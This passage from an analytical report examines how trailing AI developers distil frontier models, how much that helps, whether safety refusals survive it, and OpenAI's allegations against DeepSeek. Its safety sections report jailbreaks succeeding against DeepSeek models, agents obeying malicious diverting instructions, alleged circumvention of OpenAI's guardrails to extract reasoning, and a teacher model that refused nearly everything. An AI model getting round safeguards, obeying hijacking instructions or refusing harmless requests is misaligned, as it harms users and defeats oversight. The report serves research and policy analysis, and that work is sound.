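Later comparisons make the advantage look less certain. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) notes that DeepSeek's distilled model beat its counterpart by an average of 13 points, but the difference was only 2 points in a similar comparison by the French company Mistral. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) reports that a student trained on just 920 examples beat three published models trained by reinforcement learning alone, including DAPO. However, Javaheri and colleagues found that DAPO outscored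 DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter student, averaging 93.6% to the student's 91.4%. Another model trained by reinforcement learning averaged only 85.1%, possibly because its practice questions were too easy. DeepSeek's own comparison therefore probably overstates how much traces would help a follower that is good at reinforcement learning.

### A thousand examples

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed in *s1* that a student model may need as few as 1,000 reasoning traces. They collected 59,000 questions, most of them mathematical, and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking answer them with full reasoning. To choose the 1,000, they dropped questions that either of two Qwen models could already solve, then selected from 50 subject areas, favouring long traces. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on 16 chips, or about 7 GPU-hours, which would cost $14 at the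 hourly rate DeepSeek assumed for similar chips.

On AIME 2024, the model's score rose from 8 correct answers out of 30 to 15. It reached 17 when the researchers made the model reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. The teacher scored 18. Training on all 59,000 traces took 394 GPU-hours and produced one more correct answer than training on the chosen 1,000, while training on 1,000 traces picked at random produced only 11 correct answers. With so few problems, a difference of one or two answers means little, but the choice of questions clearly mattered more than their number.

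Only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions were correct. If the student had mainly been absorbing facts, so many wrong answers should have done more harm. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned to reason in pretraining, its initial training on trillions of tokens of text, and that the traces merely activated this ability. If that's right, how much reasoning ability a follower can activate depends on its own base model. The 2023 advice about better base models would then still hold, though the pessimism about imitation no longer seems justified.

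Training on traces also does not improve every skill. *Quantifying the Capability Boundary of DeepSeek Models* (2025) tested R1's students on a wider range of tasks. The Qwen students gained 9.5% on average in logical reasoning and the Llama students 19.9%, but their overall gains were only 1.6% and 2.7%. Several students got worse at understanding text, extracting information from it or writing it.

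### When the teacher hides its reasoning

Since most closed providers now hide full reasoning traces, a trailing developer often has to train on answers alone or with summaries of the reasoning. How much this hurts the student depends on the task. Jiang trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 answers from Qwen3-14B, with and without the reasoning. Removing the reasoning cut the student's mathematics score from 67.8% to 31.4% but did not hurt its programming, probably because finished code contains most of the reasoning that matters. Part of the drop in mathematics may have occurred because the student learned to skip its own reasoning.

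Training a student on partial reasoning can be worse than training it on none. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) trained a student to carry out tasks on websites. The student succeeded at 41.5% of tasks when its training data included the teacher's full visible reasoning, and at 33.6% when it included no reasoning. Cutting off each passage of reasoning after 500 characters lowered success to 31.0%, and cutting it off after 250 lowered success to 26.8%, possibly because the student learned to stop in the middle of a thought.

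Another result in the same paper is closer to what providers do. When the researchers gave the teacher a larger thinking budget, its student succeeded at only 24.4% of tasks. They suspect that the teacher did more of its reasoning out of sight and wrote something more like a summary.

*Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) found a smaller effect in the same direction. It compared two teachers with almost identical accuracy, one of which had learned to reason more briefly. The briefer teacher's student scored 56.9%, compared with 59.0% for the other student. None of these experiments used the summaries that closed providers show, but a follower that trains directly on such summaries may well lose more performance than the amount of missing text suggests.

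### Marking the student's own attempts

A follower can also let the student do its own reasoning and use the teacher to grade its answers. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to do this with text alone. For each mathematics problem, the teacher writes four answers and the student writes eight. The teacher compares them and writes four to twelve weighted criteria. It then grades every answer against each criterion, without being told which model wrote it. An answer's reward in reinforcement learning is the weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

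In one example, the problem had no solution, and neither of two student attempts proved this. The better attempt contained sound partial reasoning and met criteria worth 17 of 22 points, for a reward of 0.77. The other made up a derivation and guessed a number. It earned 5 points for giving a final answer, for a reward of 0.23. With a single overall grade, their scores were much closer, at 0.70 and 0.55.

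Hong and colleagues compared their method with two others on four mathematics competitions. The student was Qwen3-4B and the teacher was Qwen3-30B-A3B. Because the teacher is an open-weight model, the researchers could also test a method that needs its probabilities.

| Training of the student | What the teacher supplies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 15.6% |
| Copying the teacher's answers | Text | 17.3% |
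| Teacher scores each token of the student's attempts | Probabilities | 32.8% |
| Teacher marks the attempts against criteria | Text | 45.9% |
| (The teacher itself) | | 56.5% |

The text-only method outperformed the one with fuller access. On one set of attempts, the criteria ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one about 90% of the time. The teacher's probabilities did so only about 35% of the time, which is worse than chance, perhaps because they are higher for fluent text that resembles the teacher's own. Hiding probabilities may therefore protect a closed model less than expected. With GPT-5.2 as the teacher, the same student's score on AIME 2024 rose from 24.2% to 65.0%.

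These gains are probably smaller than they look. The student started with its step-by-step reasoning mode switched off, so it may have had a lot of unused ability. Hong and colleagues' main comparisons also leave out reinforcement learning with automatic checking of answers, the free alternative for competition problems. Gains have so far been smaller in fields where answers are harder to check. With GPT-5.2 as teacher, scores on science and medical questions rose by less than 2 points.

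Chat ratings can mislead. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* reports that a Qwen student with 14 billion parameters became comparable to its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, in an automatic evaluation of chat answers. When Hong and colleagues applied the same method to their smaller student, the student gained only 3 points on AIME 2024, compared with 41 from marking against criteria.

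A closed teacher can also write corrections to the student's attempts, as in Ishmam and Marino's work on web agents. The training procedure in *EvoOPD* (2026) also adapts what it requests from such a teacher.

### Coding agents

Much of the commercial value of recent models lies in longer tasks, such as fixing bugs in a large program. A coding agent reads files, edits them, runs tests and tries again, and the record of one run can exceed 128,000 tokens. SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro measure how many real software problems an agent resolves. A fix counts only if it passes the required tests.

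Training on large collections of copied runs has produced capable small agents. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) used 313,000 runs from the open-weight model Qwen3-Coder-480B, and its 32-billion-parameter student resolved 62.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. *Open-SWE-Traces* (2026) gathered more than 200,000 runs in nine programming languages from two other open-weight models. It reports 61.7% on SWE-bench Verified but only 36.8% on SWE-bench Pro.

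Selecting examples carefully can replace some of this volume, as it did in s1. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) used the known fix for each fault to help generate short, well-grounded runs. Training on just 1,800 of these runs improved success rates by up to 10.8 points.

A student model that is already good can get worse by copying its teacher. In *SWE-OPD* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3.5-9B resolved 57.9% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified before fine-tuning on a larger model's runs on 5,000 tasks, and 54.8% afterward. The training data included the teacher's failed runs, and the researchers expect that removing these would recover part of the loss. The student reached 61.7% when it attempted the tasks itself and the teacher scored each token it wrote, compared with 59.2% under ordinary reinforcement learning.

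Scoring also helped a much larger student, GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion parameters. With a DeepSeek model as teacher, it improved from 35.8% to 39.7% on SWE-bench Pro. A comparable run with a different teacher took 768 GPU-hours. But this kind of scoring requires the teacher's probabilities, so in practice the teacher has to be an open-weight model.

A trailing developer with a weak agent can improve it quickly by training it on runs copied from the teacher. If the agent is already good, the developer has to filter those runs carefully or use the teacher in another way, and should expect gains of a few points.

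### Distillation and ordinary training at equal compute

The experiments described so far began with a pretrained student. Distillation can also replace ordinary pretraining, with the student learning to match the teacher's probabilities for the next token instead of predicting the actual one. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods at equal compute, using models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and up to 512 billion tokens of text.

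The total cost, measured in arithmetic operations, is roughly

$$\text{compute} \approx \underbrace{6N_S D_S}_{\text{train student}} + \underbrace{2N_T D_S}_{\text{run teacher}} + \underbrace{6N_T D_T}_{\text{train teacher}}$$

where $N_S$ and $N_T$ are the numbers of parameters in the student and the teacher, and $D_S$ and $D_T$ are the numbers of tokens used to train them. (Busbridge and colleagues use a more exact count.) If the teacher has three times as many parameters as the student, running it costs as much as training the student, so the bill doubles even before anyone pays for the teacher's own training.

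If a developer would have to train a teacher for a single student, training the student in the ordinary way always gives a better result for the same total compute. If a teacher already exists, distillation gives a better result up to a certain amount of compute, and this threshold rises with the size of the student. Beyond it, ordinary training does as well or better, because the student then has enough real text to learn from, while the teacher's errors limit a distilled student.

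A follower is in the favourable position because the leader has already paid to train the teacher, and the follower pays only to run it, at the provider's price. However, the law requires access to the teacher's probabilities, so it applies directly to open-weight teachers and only by analogy to text from a closed model. It also estimates how well a student predicts text, which is an imperfect guide to its skill at mathematics or coding.

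### The capacity gap

A better teacher doesn't always give a better student. Busbridge and colleagues describe the relationship with the formula

$$L_S = L_T + g\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D_S^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}, \qquad g = \frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1 + \left(\frac{L_T}{d_1\,\tilde{L}_S}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}$$

$L_S$ and $L_T$ are the student's and teacher's losses, which measure how badly each model predicts text. $\tilde{L}_S$ is the loss the student would have reached by ordinary training, and the remaining letters are positive constants estimated from the experiments.

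Everything after $L_T$ in the first equation measures how poorly the student mimics the teacher. A larger student or more training text reduces it, but as the teacher improves and $L_T$ falls, $g$ rises, because a better teacher is harder to mimic. At first the student still improves overall, but past a certain point the loss in mimicry outweighs the gain from the better teacher, and a stronger teacher produces a worse student. This effect is called the capacity gap, and the point where it begins depends on how good the student would have been without a teacher, so a strong student can make use of a stronger teacher.

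Similarly, reasoning traces from larger teachers do not always train students better. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026), teachers with 671 and 235 billion parameters often gave worse results than the much smaller QwQ-32B. R1 was a poor teacher for a student with 3 billion parameters. Teachers from model families distant from the student's, such as OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS, also often did worse, perhaps because their reasoning differed too much from the student's. The paper found no simple rule for matching teachers with students.

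A small company that distils the best model may therefore gain less than it hoped. The gap between teacher and student is probably less of an obstacle for the largest followers, whose own models are only months behind.

### Can a student surpass its teacher?

The small mathematical model of catching up assumed that copying can't take a student past its teacher, but in pretraining it sometimes can. Busbridge and colleagues saw some students predict text better than their teachers did. Their formula can't account for this because it always predicts a higher loss for the student than for the teacher. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) found that weaker teachers could improve stronger students, and that teachers of the student's own size worked better than larger ones when there was plenty of training text.

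The student reasoning models discussed here mostly came close to their teachers without passing them. The s1 model solved 17 problems and its teacher solved 18. R1's best student scored 7 points below R1 on AIME, and Hong and colleagues' student was still 11 points behind its teacher after the best training. *Open-SWE-Traces* describes its agents as "tethered" to their teachers, and they probably inherit their teachers' systematic errors.

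The teacher's level is a reasonable ceiling for copying alone, but a follower that uses copying as a starting point can exceed it. The follower can ask the same question several times and keep only correct answers, so that the training data is better than the teacher's average work. It can combine teachers with different strengths. It can also continue with reinforcement learning, which DeepSeek left out for its distilled students although it expected substantial gains.

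### From small students to large developers

Most of the students in these experiments have between 4 and 32 billion parameters, and the largest has 106 billion. DeepSeek's R1 has about 660 billion and gained much of its reasoning ability through reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during a reinforcement learning stage that rewarded correct answers and the right format and used no example traces. DeepSeek tried the same approach on two early models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, but their AIME scores did not improve meaningfully. Small models may therefore need a teacher more than large ones do, which would make these experiments a poor guide to how much a trailing developer's large model depends on distillation.

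Size could also have the opposite effect. In Busbridge and colleagues' results, larger students benefit from distillation up to a higher level of compute, and stronger students can learn from better teachers. These curves do not establish what happens at a scale dozens of times larger.

It is also hard to find a base model that has not learned from other models, because base models train on web pages, many of which now contain model-written text. DeepSeek tried to deal with this by repeating its reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the standard version of Qwen2-Math-7B. So the method works without exposure to o1's reasoning, but the experiment does not show what the base model had learned from the ordinary answers of earlier chatbots.

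The tests also cover a narrow range of skills. Competition math problems and software bugs have solutions that a program can check, so good training data is easy to select and progress is easy to measure. The experiments provide much less evidence about whether student models learn to plan a research project or judge which of two designs will still work in five years, abilities that leading developers might have the strongest reasons to withhold.

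Finally, higher test scores don't show how much time distillation saves. A follower without access to a teacher would spend its money and staff on other ways to improve its model, such as hiring people to write examples or building more practice environments. To measure the time saved, a company would have to train two copies of a large model on equal budgets, one with a rival's answers and one without, and see how long the second took to catch up. Companies that could afford this experiment have little reason to run it and even less reason to publish the result.

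## Whether safeguards survive distillation

In February 2026, Anthropic warned that models built through unauthorised distillation are "unlikely to retain" its safeguards, but it offered no experiment to support this. The White House made a related claim in a memo that April. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, the science adviser Michael Kratsios warned that distillation can strip away guardrails that keep answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". These guardrails differ from Anthropic's safeguards, and a student model could lose one set and keep the other.

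Safeguards can be lost in several ways. The follower may collect no refusals to train the student on, or later training may weaken refusals the student learned. The provider's filters stay on its own servers, and the follower may choose not to build any.

### Refusals missing from the data

A trailing developer that wants a good coding model asks the frontier model coding questions, and the answers contain few refusals. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026), a paper on defences against distillation, says that distilled models often lose their teacher's safety training. It cites two studies, only one of which fits the claim well.

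In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) sent 48,000 harmless questions to Meditron-7B, a medical model, and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 25,000 of the answers for about $12. They then gave 50 harmful medical requests to the fine-tuned student, the Meditron teacher and the original Llama. An automatic classifier rated 86% of the student's answers unsafe, compared with 66% of the teacher's and 46% of the original Llama's. On 5,000 machine-written harmful requests, the figures were 65%, 49% and 48%.

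The student clearly became less safe, but this is weak evidence that it lost its teacher's safeguards. Meditron gave unsafe answers to two-thirds of the 50 requests, so it had few safeguards to pass on. The student may not have learned much from Meditron either. By one measure of similarity, its answers were less like Meditron's than the original Llama's were, though by another they were slightly more like them. Jahan and Sun also didn't train a comparison model on medical answers from another source, so any medical fine-tuning might have had the same effect.

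### Further training weakens existing refusals

In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) included the kind of comparison that Jahan and Sun left out. They took three small chat models that already refused harmful requests and trained them on about 15,000 harmless instructions. One version of each student learned only from the dataset's answers, while the other also learned to match the output probabilities of a larger model from the same family. For each student, the table shows how often harmful requests succeeded on the test where distillation did the most damage.

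| Student and test | Before training | Fine-tuned without a teacher | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B (HarmBench) | 12.2% | 22.5% | 39.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B (SORRY-Bench) | 16.0% | 53.2% | 51.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B (HarmBench) | 17.7% | 31.9% | 30.8% |

Training without a teacher weakened safeguards as much as distillation did in Gemma and Qwen. Distillation was clearly worse only in Llama. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from further training itself, regardless of where the examples came from.

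These results come from training data with the usual markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. When the researchers removed the markers, harmful requests succeeded against the distilled Gemma only 19.2% of the time, but the model also improved less at following instructions. A follower building a chatbot would probably keep the markers.

Studies of reasoning models have had mixed results. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) found that six models refused risky questions significantly less often after distillation from DeepSeek, especially questions involving discrimination. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found that models distilled from reasoning models gave toxic answers to harmless prompts about as often as ordinary chat models (20.3% compared with 17.7%). The distilled models agreed with stereotypes more than twice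 as often (10.5% compared with 4.9%). But in one test that pressed the models to reveal private information, they leaked it 49.7% of the time, compared with 96.5% for the ordinary models.

Budathoki and colleagues took a student model that already had safety training and taught it something else. A large trailing developer can instead distill into a base model first and add its own safety training at the end. Erosion of safety training is therefore probably a bigger problem for a startup that fine-tunes a finished chatbot than for a company like Alibaba.

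### Copying refusals on purpose

A follower could also collect the teacher's refusals, but training on them can make the student less safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) sent about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages to OpenAI's o1-mini and trained three open-weight models on its safe replies. They then tried to get harmful answers from the students with 3,150 new prompts. Gemma 2 2B gave harmful answers 21.6% of the time, up from 5.0% before training, and Qwen3 8B did so 8.3% of the time, up from 5.7%. Llama 3 8B went from 12.5% to 13.9%, which was not a statistically significant change. The teacher's rate was 3.1%.

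About a third of o1-mini's replies carefully discussed topics close to a harmful subject, such as controversial history, instead of plainly refusing. A small student may learn from these replies to engage with the subject without learning where to stop. When Zhang and colleagues removed them, the damage shrank and in some cases turned into an improvement. All three students also lost 5 to 8 points on a mathematics test.

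Reasoning traces can cause similar trouble. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that students trained on safe answers from DeepSeek's R1 still gave harmful answers. It attributed much of this to traces in which R1 wavered before reaching its safe answer. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that, on some prompts, the first sentence of reasoning largely determined whether two of R1's students would refuse. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the decision developed more gradually. The study suggests that a student trained to imitate traces may learn "the form of deliberation without its full function".

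Distillation can make a model much safer if the examples are better chosen. *EASE* (2025), the second study that Hartman and colleagues cite, is mostly about how to do this. It trained small models on safety reasoning from a 14-billion-parameter teacher, itself distilled from R1. The training reduced the success rate of attacks from 22–44% to 0–6%, with little loss of general ability. In *SafeSteer* (2026), the teacher refused nearly everything, including harmless requests, but the students learned its safety behaviour without becoming overcautious.

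A trailing developer that wants safeguards in its model can get them through distillation with fairly little effort, if it selects its training examples carefully and tests the result. It is unlikely to get them just by training on answers to coding questions.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A student might pick up its teacher's caution by accident, through what Alex Cloud and colleagues called subliminal learning. In 2025 they reported that students can acquire traits that appear nowhere in their training data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the experiment, in which the researchers told a teacher model, for example, that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tuned a student on the numbers alone. When they asked the student about its favourite animal, it sometimes answered with enthusiasm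 for cats.

Cloud and colleagues' explanation relies on the teacher and the student starting from the same base model. A simplified version goes as follows. Both models start with parameters $\theta_0$, and the teacher's trait comes from a small change $\delta$, so the teacher has parameters $\theta_0 + \delta$. On any input, the outputs of the two models then differ by about $J\delta$, where $J$ is a matrix that gives the effect of each parameter on the output. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters change by

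$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, J^{\top} J\,\delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta\theta\cdot\delta = \eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2 \ge 0,$$

where $\eta$ is a small positive number. The step therefore never takes the student away from the teacher's change, and usually takes it a little closer, even if the input has nothing to do with cats. If the student starts from a different base model, its parameters play different roles and the guarantee disappears.

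Rival labs don't normally share a base model, so the explanation gives no reason to expect Moonshot's models to pick up Claude's caution, or its hidden flaws, from harmless answers. The risk is greater when a company distils one version of an open-weight model into another.

Later work has made the condition look less strict. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) repeated the number experiment with many pairs of small models in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They counted a student as affected if it favoured the teacher's animal more than every comparison student did.

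| Teacher and student | Students affected | Median rise in preference among those affected |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same design, different starting parameters and order of training data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model families | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer between different models is therefore possible but usually weak, although one student in the middle row gained 61 points. Tang and colleagues found more consistent transfer when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities, with some transfer in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. This result applies mainly to open-weight teachers.

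Ordinary prose may carry traits between models better than numbers do. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites a study by Aden-Ali and colleagues in which a trait passed to a model with a different architecture through natural-language text, the kind of text a distiller collects. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) found the effect strong in Qwen, weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral.

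The traits in these experiments are mostly simple, such as a preference for bears. Reliably distinguishing which chemistry questions to refuse is much more complicated, and nobody has shown that this ability passes between rival labs' models in this way.

### Official tests of accused developers' models

Government testers have found weak safeguards in several models from companies that US agencies accuse of distillation. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for US models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as those built on US models to obey malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) reported that the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro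 refused every direct harmful request, but that attacks on its safeguards succeeded 98% to 100% of the time.

There is less evidence on Moonshot's Kimi models. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking for capability and political censorship in late 2025, but did not report whether it refused dangerous requests. In July 2026, CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, tested Kimi K3's hacking skills and found that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

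CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, even under attack, but never refused in ten longer tasks that involved developing working exploits. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models in the test, but much more often than the US ones.

### Filters that stay with the provider

Some of a closed model's safeguards are separate programs, run by the provider, that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones. Distillation can't copy these programs, so a trailing developer that wants the same protection has to build its own.

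In its safeguard tests on GLM-5.2, CAISI left the US providers' filters on but ran the Chinese models without extra filters, as people who download them could. That is a reasonable way to find out what a criminal could get from each product. It doesn't show how well each company trained its model to refuse, because some of the American advantage may come from the filters. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI also used downloaded weights when it tested DeepSeek's models in 2025. Those tests therefore did not measure any filters on DeepSeek's own service. Struppek and colleagues did use that service, and their attacks on the newer model still worked.

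Filters may also limit what a follower can learn. Kimi K3 does well on general tests but is much weaker at hacking. In 41 exploit tasks, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, which the best models achieved in an average of 20. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained it largely on Claude's answers, in which advanced offensive techniques would be rare because Anthropic blocks such requests. If so, a leader's filters protect against misuse of its own service and also keep a follower's model from learning dangerous skills, even though that model doesn't learn to refuse.

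CAISI's figures suggest a simpler explanation, at least for GLM-5.2, which is that the model may be weaker at long, difficult programming work of any kind. It scored about half as high as GPT-5.5 both on developing exploits (21.4 against 40.7) and on rewriting software tools in another programming language (41.7 against 78.0), a task no safety filter would block. Kimi K3 could have the same general weakness.

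### The follower's own choices

A low safety score shows that a model has weak safeguards, but not why. DeepSeek may have spent less on safety training than its American rivals, or cared less about refusing the requests that CAISI chose. A model trained entirely on the company's own data could have the same weaknesses. The official tests examined only finished models, so they could not isolate the effect of distillation. To do that, researchers would have to train two copies of a base model, one on a closed model's answers and one on comparable data from elsewhere, give both the same safety training, and test them without filters.

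Differences among the accused companies also suggest that their own decisions affect their models' safeguards. US agencies also accuse Z.AI of distillation, but CAISI found Z.AI's GLM-5.2 potentially more resistant to attacks than the other Chinese open-weight models it evaluated.

Political censorship shows that followers can add restrictions when they want them. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% when asked in English. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had used Claude to write "censorship-safe" alternatives to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects. Kratsios is therefore right that a distilled model can be less neutral than its teacher, though DeepSeek seems to have used the teacher's own outputs to add the bias.

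Even a follower that trains its model carefully can't enforce its safeguards after publishing the weights. CAISI points out that people who run GLM-5.2 on their own computers can remove its refusals, so its scores measure only how easily someone can misuse it through prompts.

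## OpenAI's 2025 allegations against DeepSeek

Experiments with small student models show what distillation can do, but not whether any large developer has relied on it. The first prominent case of suspected distillation was R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025. Within days, OpenAI said DeepSeek might have copied its models.

The debate that followed often merged three claims: that DeepSeek's models learned from text generated by OpenAI's models, that DeepSeek collected this text deliberately and against OpenAI's terms, and that copying explains why R1 was so good. The third claim is the strongest, and it doesn't follow from the first two.

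### Suspicious accounts in autumn 2024

Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data (3)* (2025) reports that Microsoft's security researchers noticed people extracting a large amount of data through OpenAI's API in autumn 2024, before R1 came out. The researchers believed these people might be linked to DeepSeek. Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest investor, alerted OpenAI. Bloomberg cited unnamed people familiar with the matter, and Microsoft declined to comment.

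The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI say they blocked suspicious accounts possibly linked to Deepseek* adds that the two companies investigated and then blocked the accounts. In TechRadar's *OpenAI says DeepSeek used its models illegally*, OpenAI confirmed on the record that it had investigated attempts to distil its models and banned the accounts responsible, but it didn't say that any of them belonged to DeepSeek.

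Neither company published the number of accounts, the amount of data, the questions asked, or the evidence linking the accounts to DeepSeek. The questions would have been especially useful for distinguishing distillation from ordinary heavy use. A company that uses the API to sort millions of customer emails also transfers a lot of text, but thousands of competition problems with requests for step-by-step solutions would look much more like distillation.

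### The accusations of January 2025

DeepSeek reported that R1 rivalled leading American models and had cost far less to build. On January 27, technology stocks lost almost $1 trillion in value. According to Nolan (2025), in *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’*, rumours of distillation had followed DeepSeek since December, when it released V3, the model on which it built R1.

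The next day David Sacks, the White House's new AI and crypto adviser, told Fox News there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, but he didn't describe it. In the longer quotation in 404 Media's *OpenAI Furious DeepSeek Might Have Stolen All the Data OpenAI Stole*, he explains how distillation works in general and then repeats the accusation. Nolan understood Sacks to mean that OpenAI had the evidence. If so, his remark doesn't independently confirm OpenAI's account.

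OpenAI's own wording was more cautious. It told the Financial Times that it had seen "some evidence" of distillation and suspected DeepSeek was responsible, according to Report's *OpenAI says it has evidence China's DeepSeek used its model* (2025). In a statement to Semafor, quoted in *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model* (2025), it said it was "reviewing indications" that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled our models". In another statement, to Fortune and TechRadar, it named no company and said only that Chinese firms and others were constantly trying to distil American models.

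OpenAI declined to give Nolan details of its evidence. It may have had a good reason, since explaining how it detects distillation could help distillers avoid detection. Nolan also pointed out that OpenAI could hardly prove what DeepSeek had done without access to DeepSeek's internal data. OpenAI can tell from its logs which answers it sent out, but it would need DeepSeek's records to tell which of them were used to train R1.

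Critics replied that OpenAI had itself trained on other people's work without permission, and 404 Media found the complaint hilarious. That criticism may reduce sympathy for OpenAI, but it doesn't affect whether the accusation is true.

### What OpenAI told the government

OpenAI had promised to share information as it learned more. In March 2025 it sent the White House a long submission on AI policy. In it, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, called DeepSeek "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled". Lehane argued that R1 mattered as a sign of how close the competition had become, because its reasoning was "at best on par with several US models". Lehane also claimed that DeepSeek's models helped too readily with identity fraud and intellectual property theft, but never mentioned distillation.

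OpenAI may still have stood by the charge despite that omission. The submission was public, and OpenAI stated that it contained no confidential information. OpenAI also used it to ask the government to protect AI developers' right to learn from copyrighted works, and complaining in the same document that DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs might have seemed inconsistent.

In April, the House Select Committee on China published a report with a much more specific accusation. It concluded that it was "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation. It said DeepSeek staff used aliases, bought dozens of accounts and paid through international banking channels to hide their identities. The committee based its conclusion on meetings with American industry leaders, who said they had "high confidence" that this had happened. The committee didn't name these leaders or publish the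 account records.

The committee also quoted a letter from OpenAI, which CyberScoop attributes to an unnamed executive. The letter makes three main allegations:

- DeepSeek employees got around the guardrails in OpenAI's models to extract reasoning.
- They used OpenAI's models to grade answers and to filter and transform training data.
- R1's reasoning has structures and turns of phrase that resemble those of OpenAI's models.

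OpenAI had moved from "reviewing indications" to making direct allegations about DeepSeek employees. The letter says that reasoning outputs "can be used" for distillation, but the quoted passage does not say that DeepSeek trained R1 on the outputs it extracted. The allegation about grading and filtering describes actual use but does not identify the model that benefited.

Outsiders cannot easily assess the resemblance between R1's reasoning and OpenAI's. OpenAI hid the full reasoning of o1, its first reasoning model, so only OpenAI could compare the two properly, and the quoted passage gives no examples or measurements. Two models can also reason similarly because they trained on similar web pages or because similar habits help with mathematics. The committee kept the letter on file, so the public has only the extracts.

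### DeepSeek's account

DeepSeek didn't immediately answer Bloomberg's questions in January. Its fullest reply came in September 2025, when Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper with supplementary material and the exchanges with referees. DeepSeek told the referees R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

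DeepSeek was less categorical about V3-Base, the pretrained model underneath R1. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes the supplementary material, where DeepSeek says it pretrained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books and added no synthetic data. But DeepSeek also says that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, which "may lead the base model to acquire knowledge from other powerful models indirectly". DeepSeek called this incidental, according to a Reuters article carried by The Sun Malaysia.

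DeepSeek also said it had not intentionally included OpenAI-generated data in the cooldown, the final stage of pretraining. Developers often save their best data for this stage, so good answers from a rival's model could have an unusually large effect there.

The published account is less clear about the steps between V3-Base and R1. DeepSeek first fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand long reasoning examples, which it called cold-start data. It produced them by prompting models for detailed answers, collecting readable outputs from R1-Zero, and having people clean up the results. DeepSeek also reused some of V3's fine-tuning data to train R1 on tasks other than reasoning. CRFM credited DeepSeek with clarifying in the Nature paper how models such as V3 helped generate data, but found that the company still hadn't fully explained how it acquired the data used to turn V3 into R1.

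The referees couldn't check R1's training data for OpenAI outputs because DeepSeek didn't publish it. One of them, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, said he couldn't be completely sure that R1 hadn't trained on OpenAI examples. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called DeepSeek's denial "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* discusses its author's later commentary, which objects that the opaque data makes the study hard to reproduce.

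### Did DeepSeek copy on purpose?

DeepSeek acknowledges that V3-Base's training data contained OpenAI's outputs, which comes close to conceding that the model learned from them. This is weak evidence of misconduct, because any developer that crawls the web will collect some chatbot answers.

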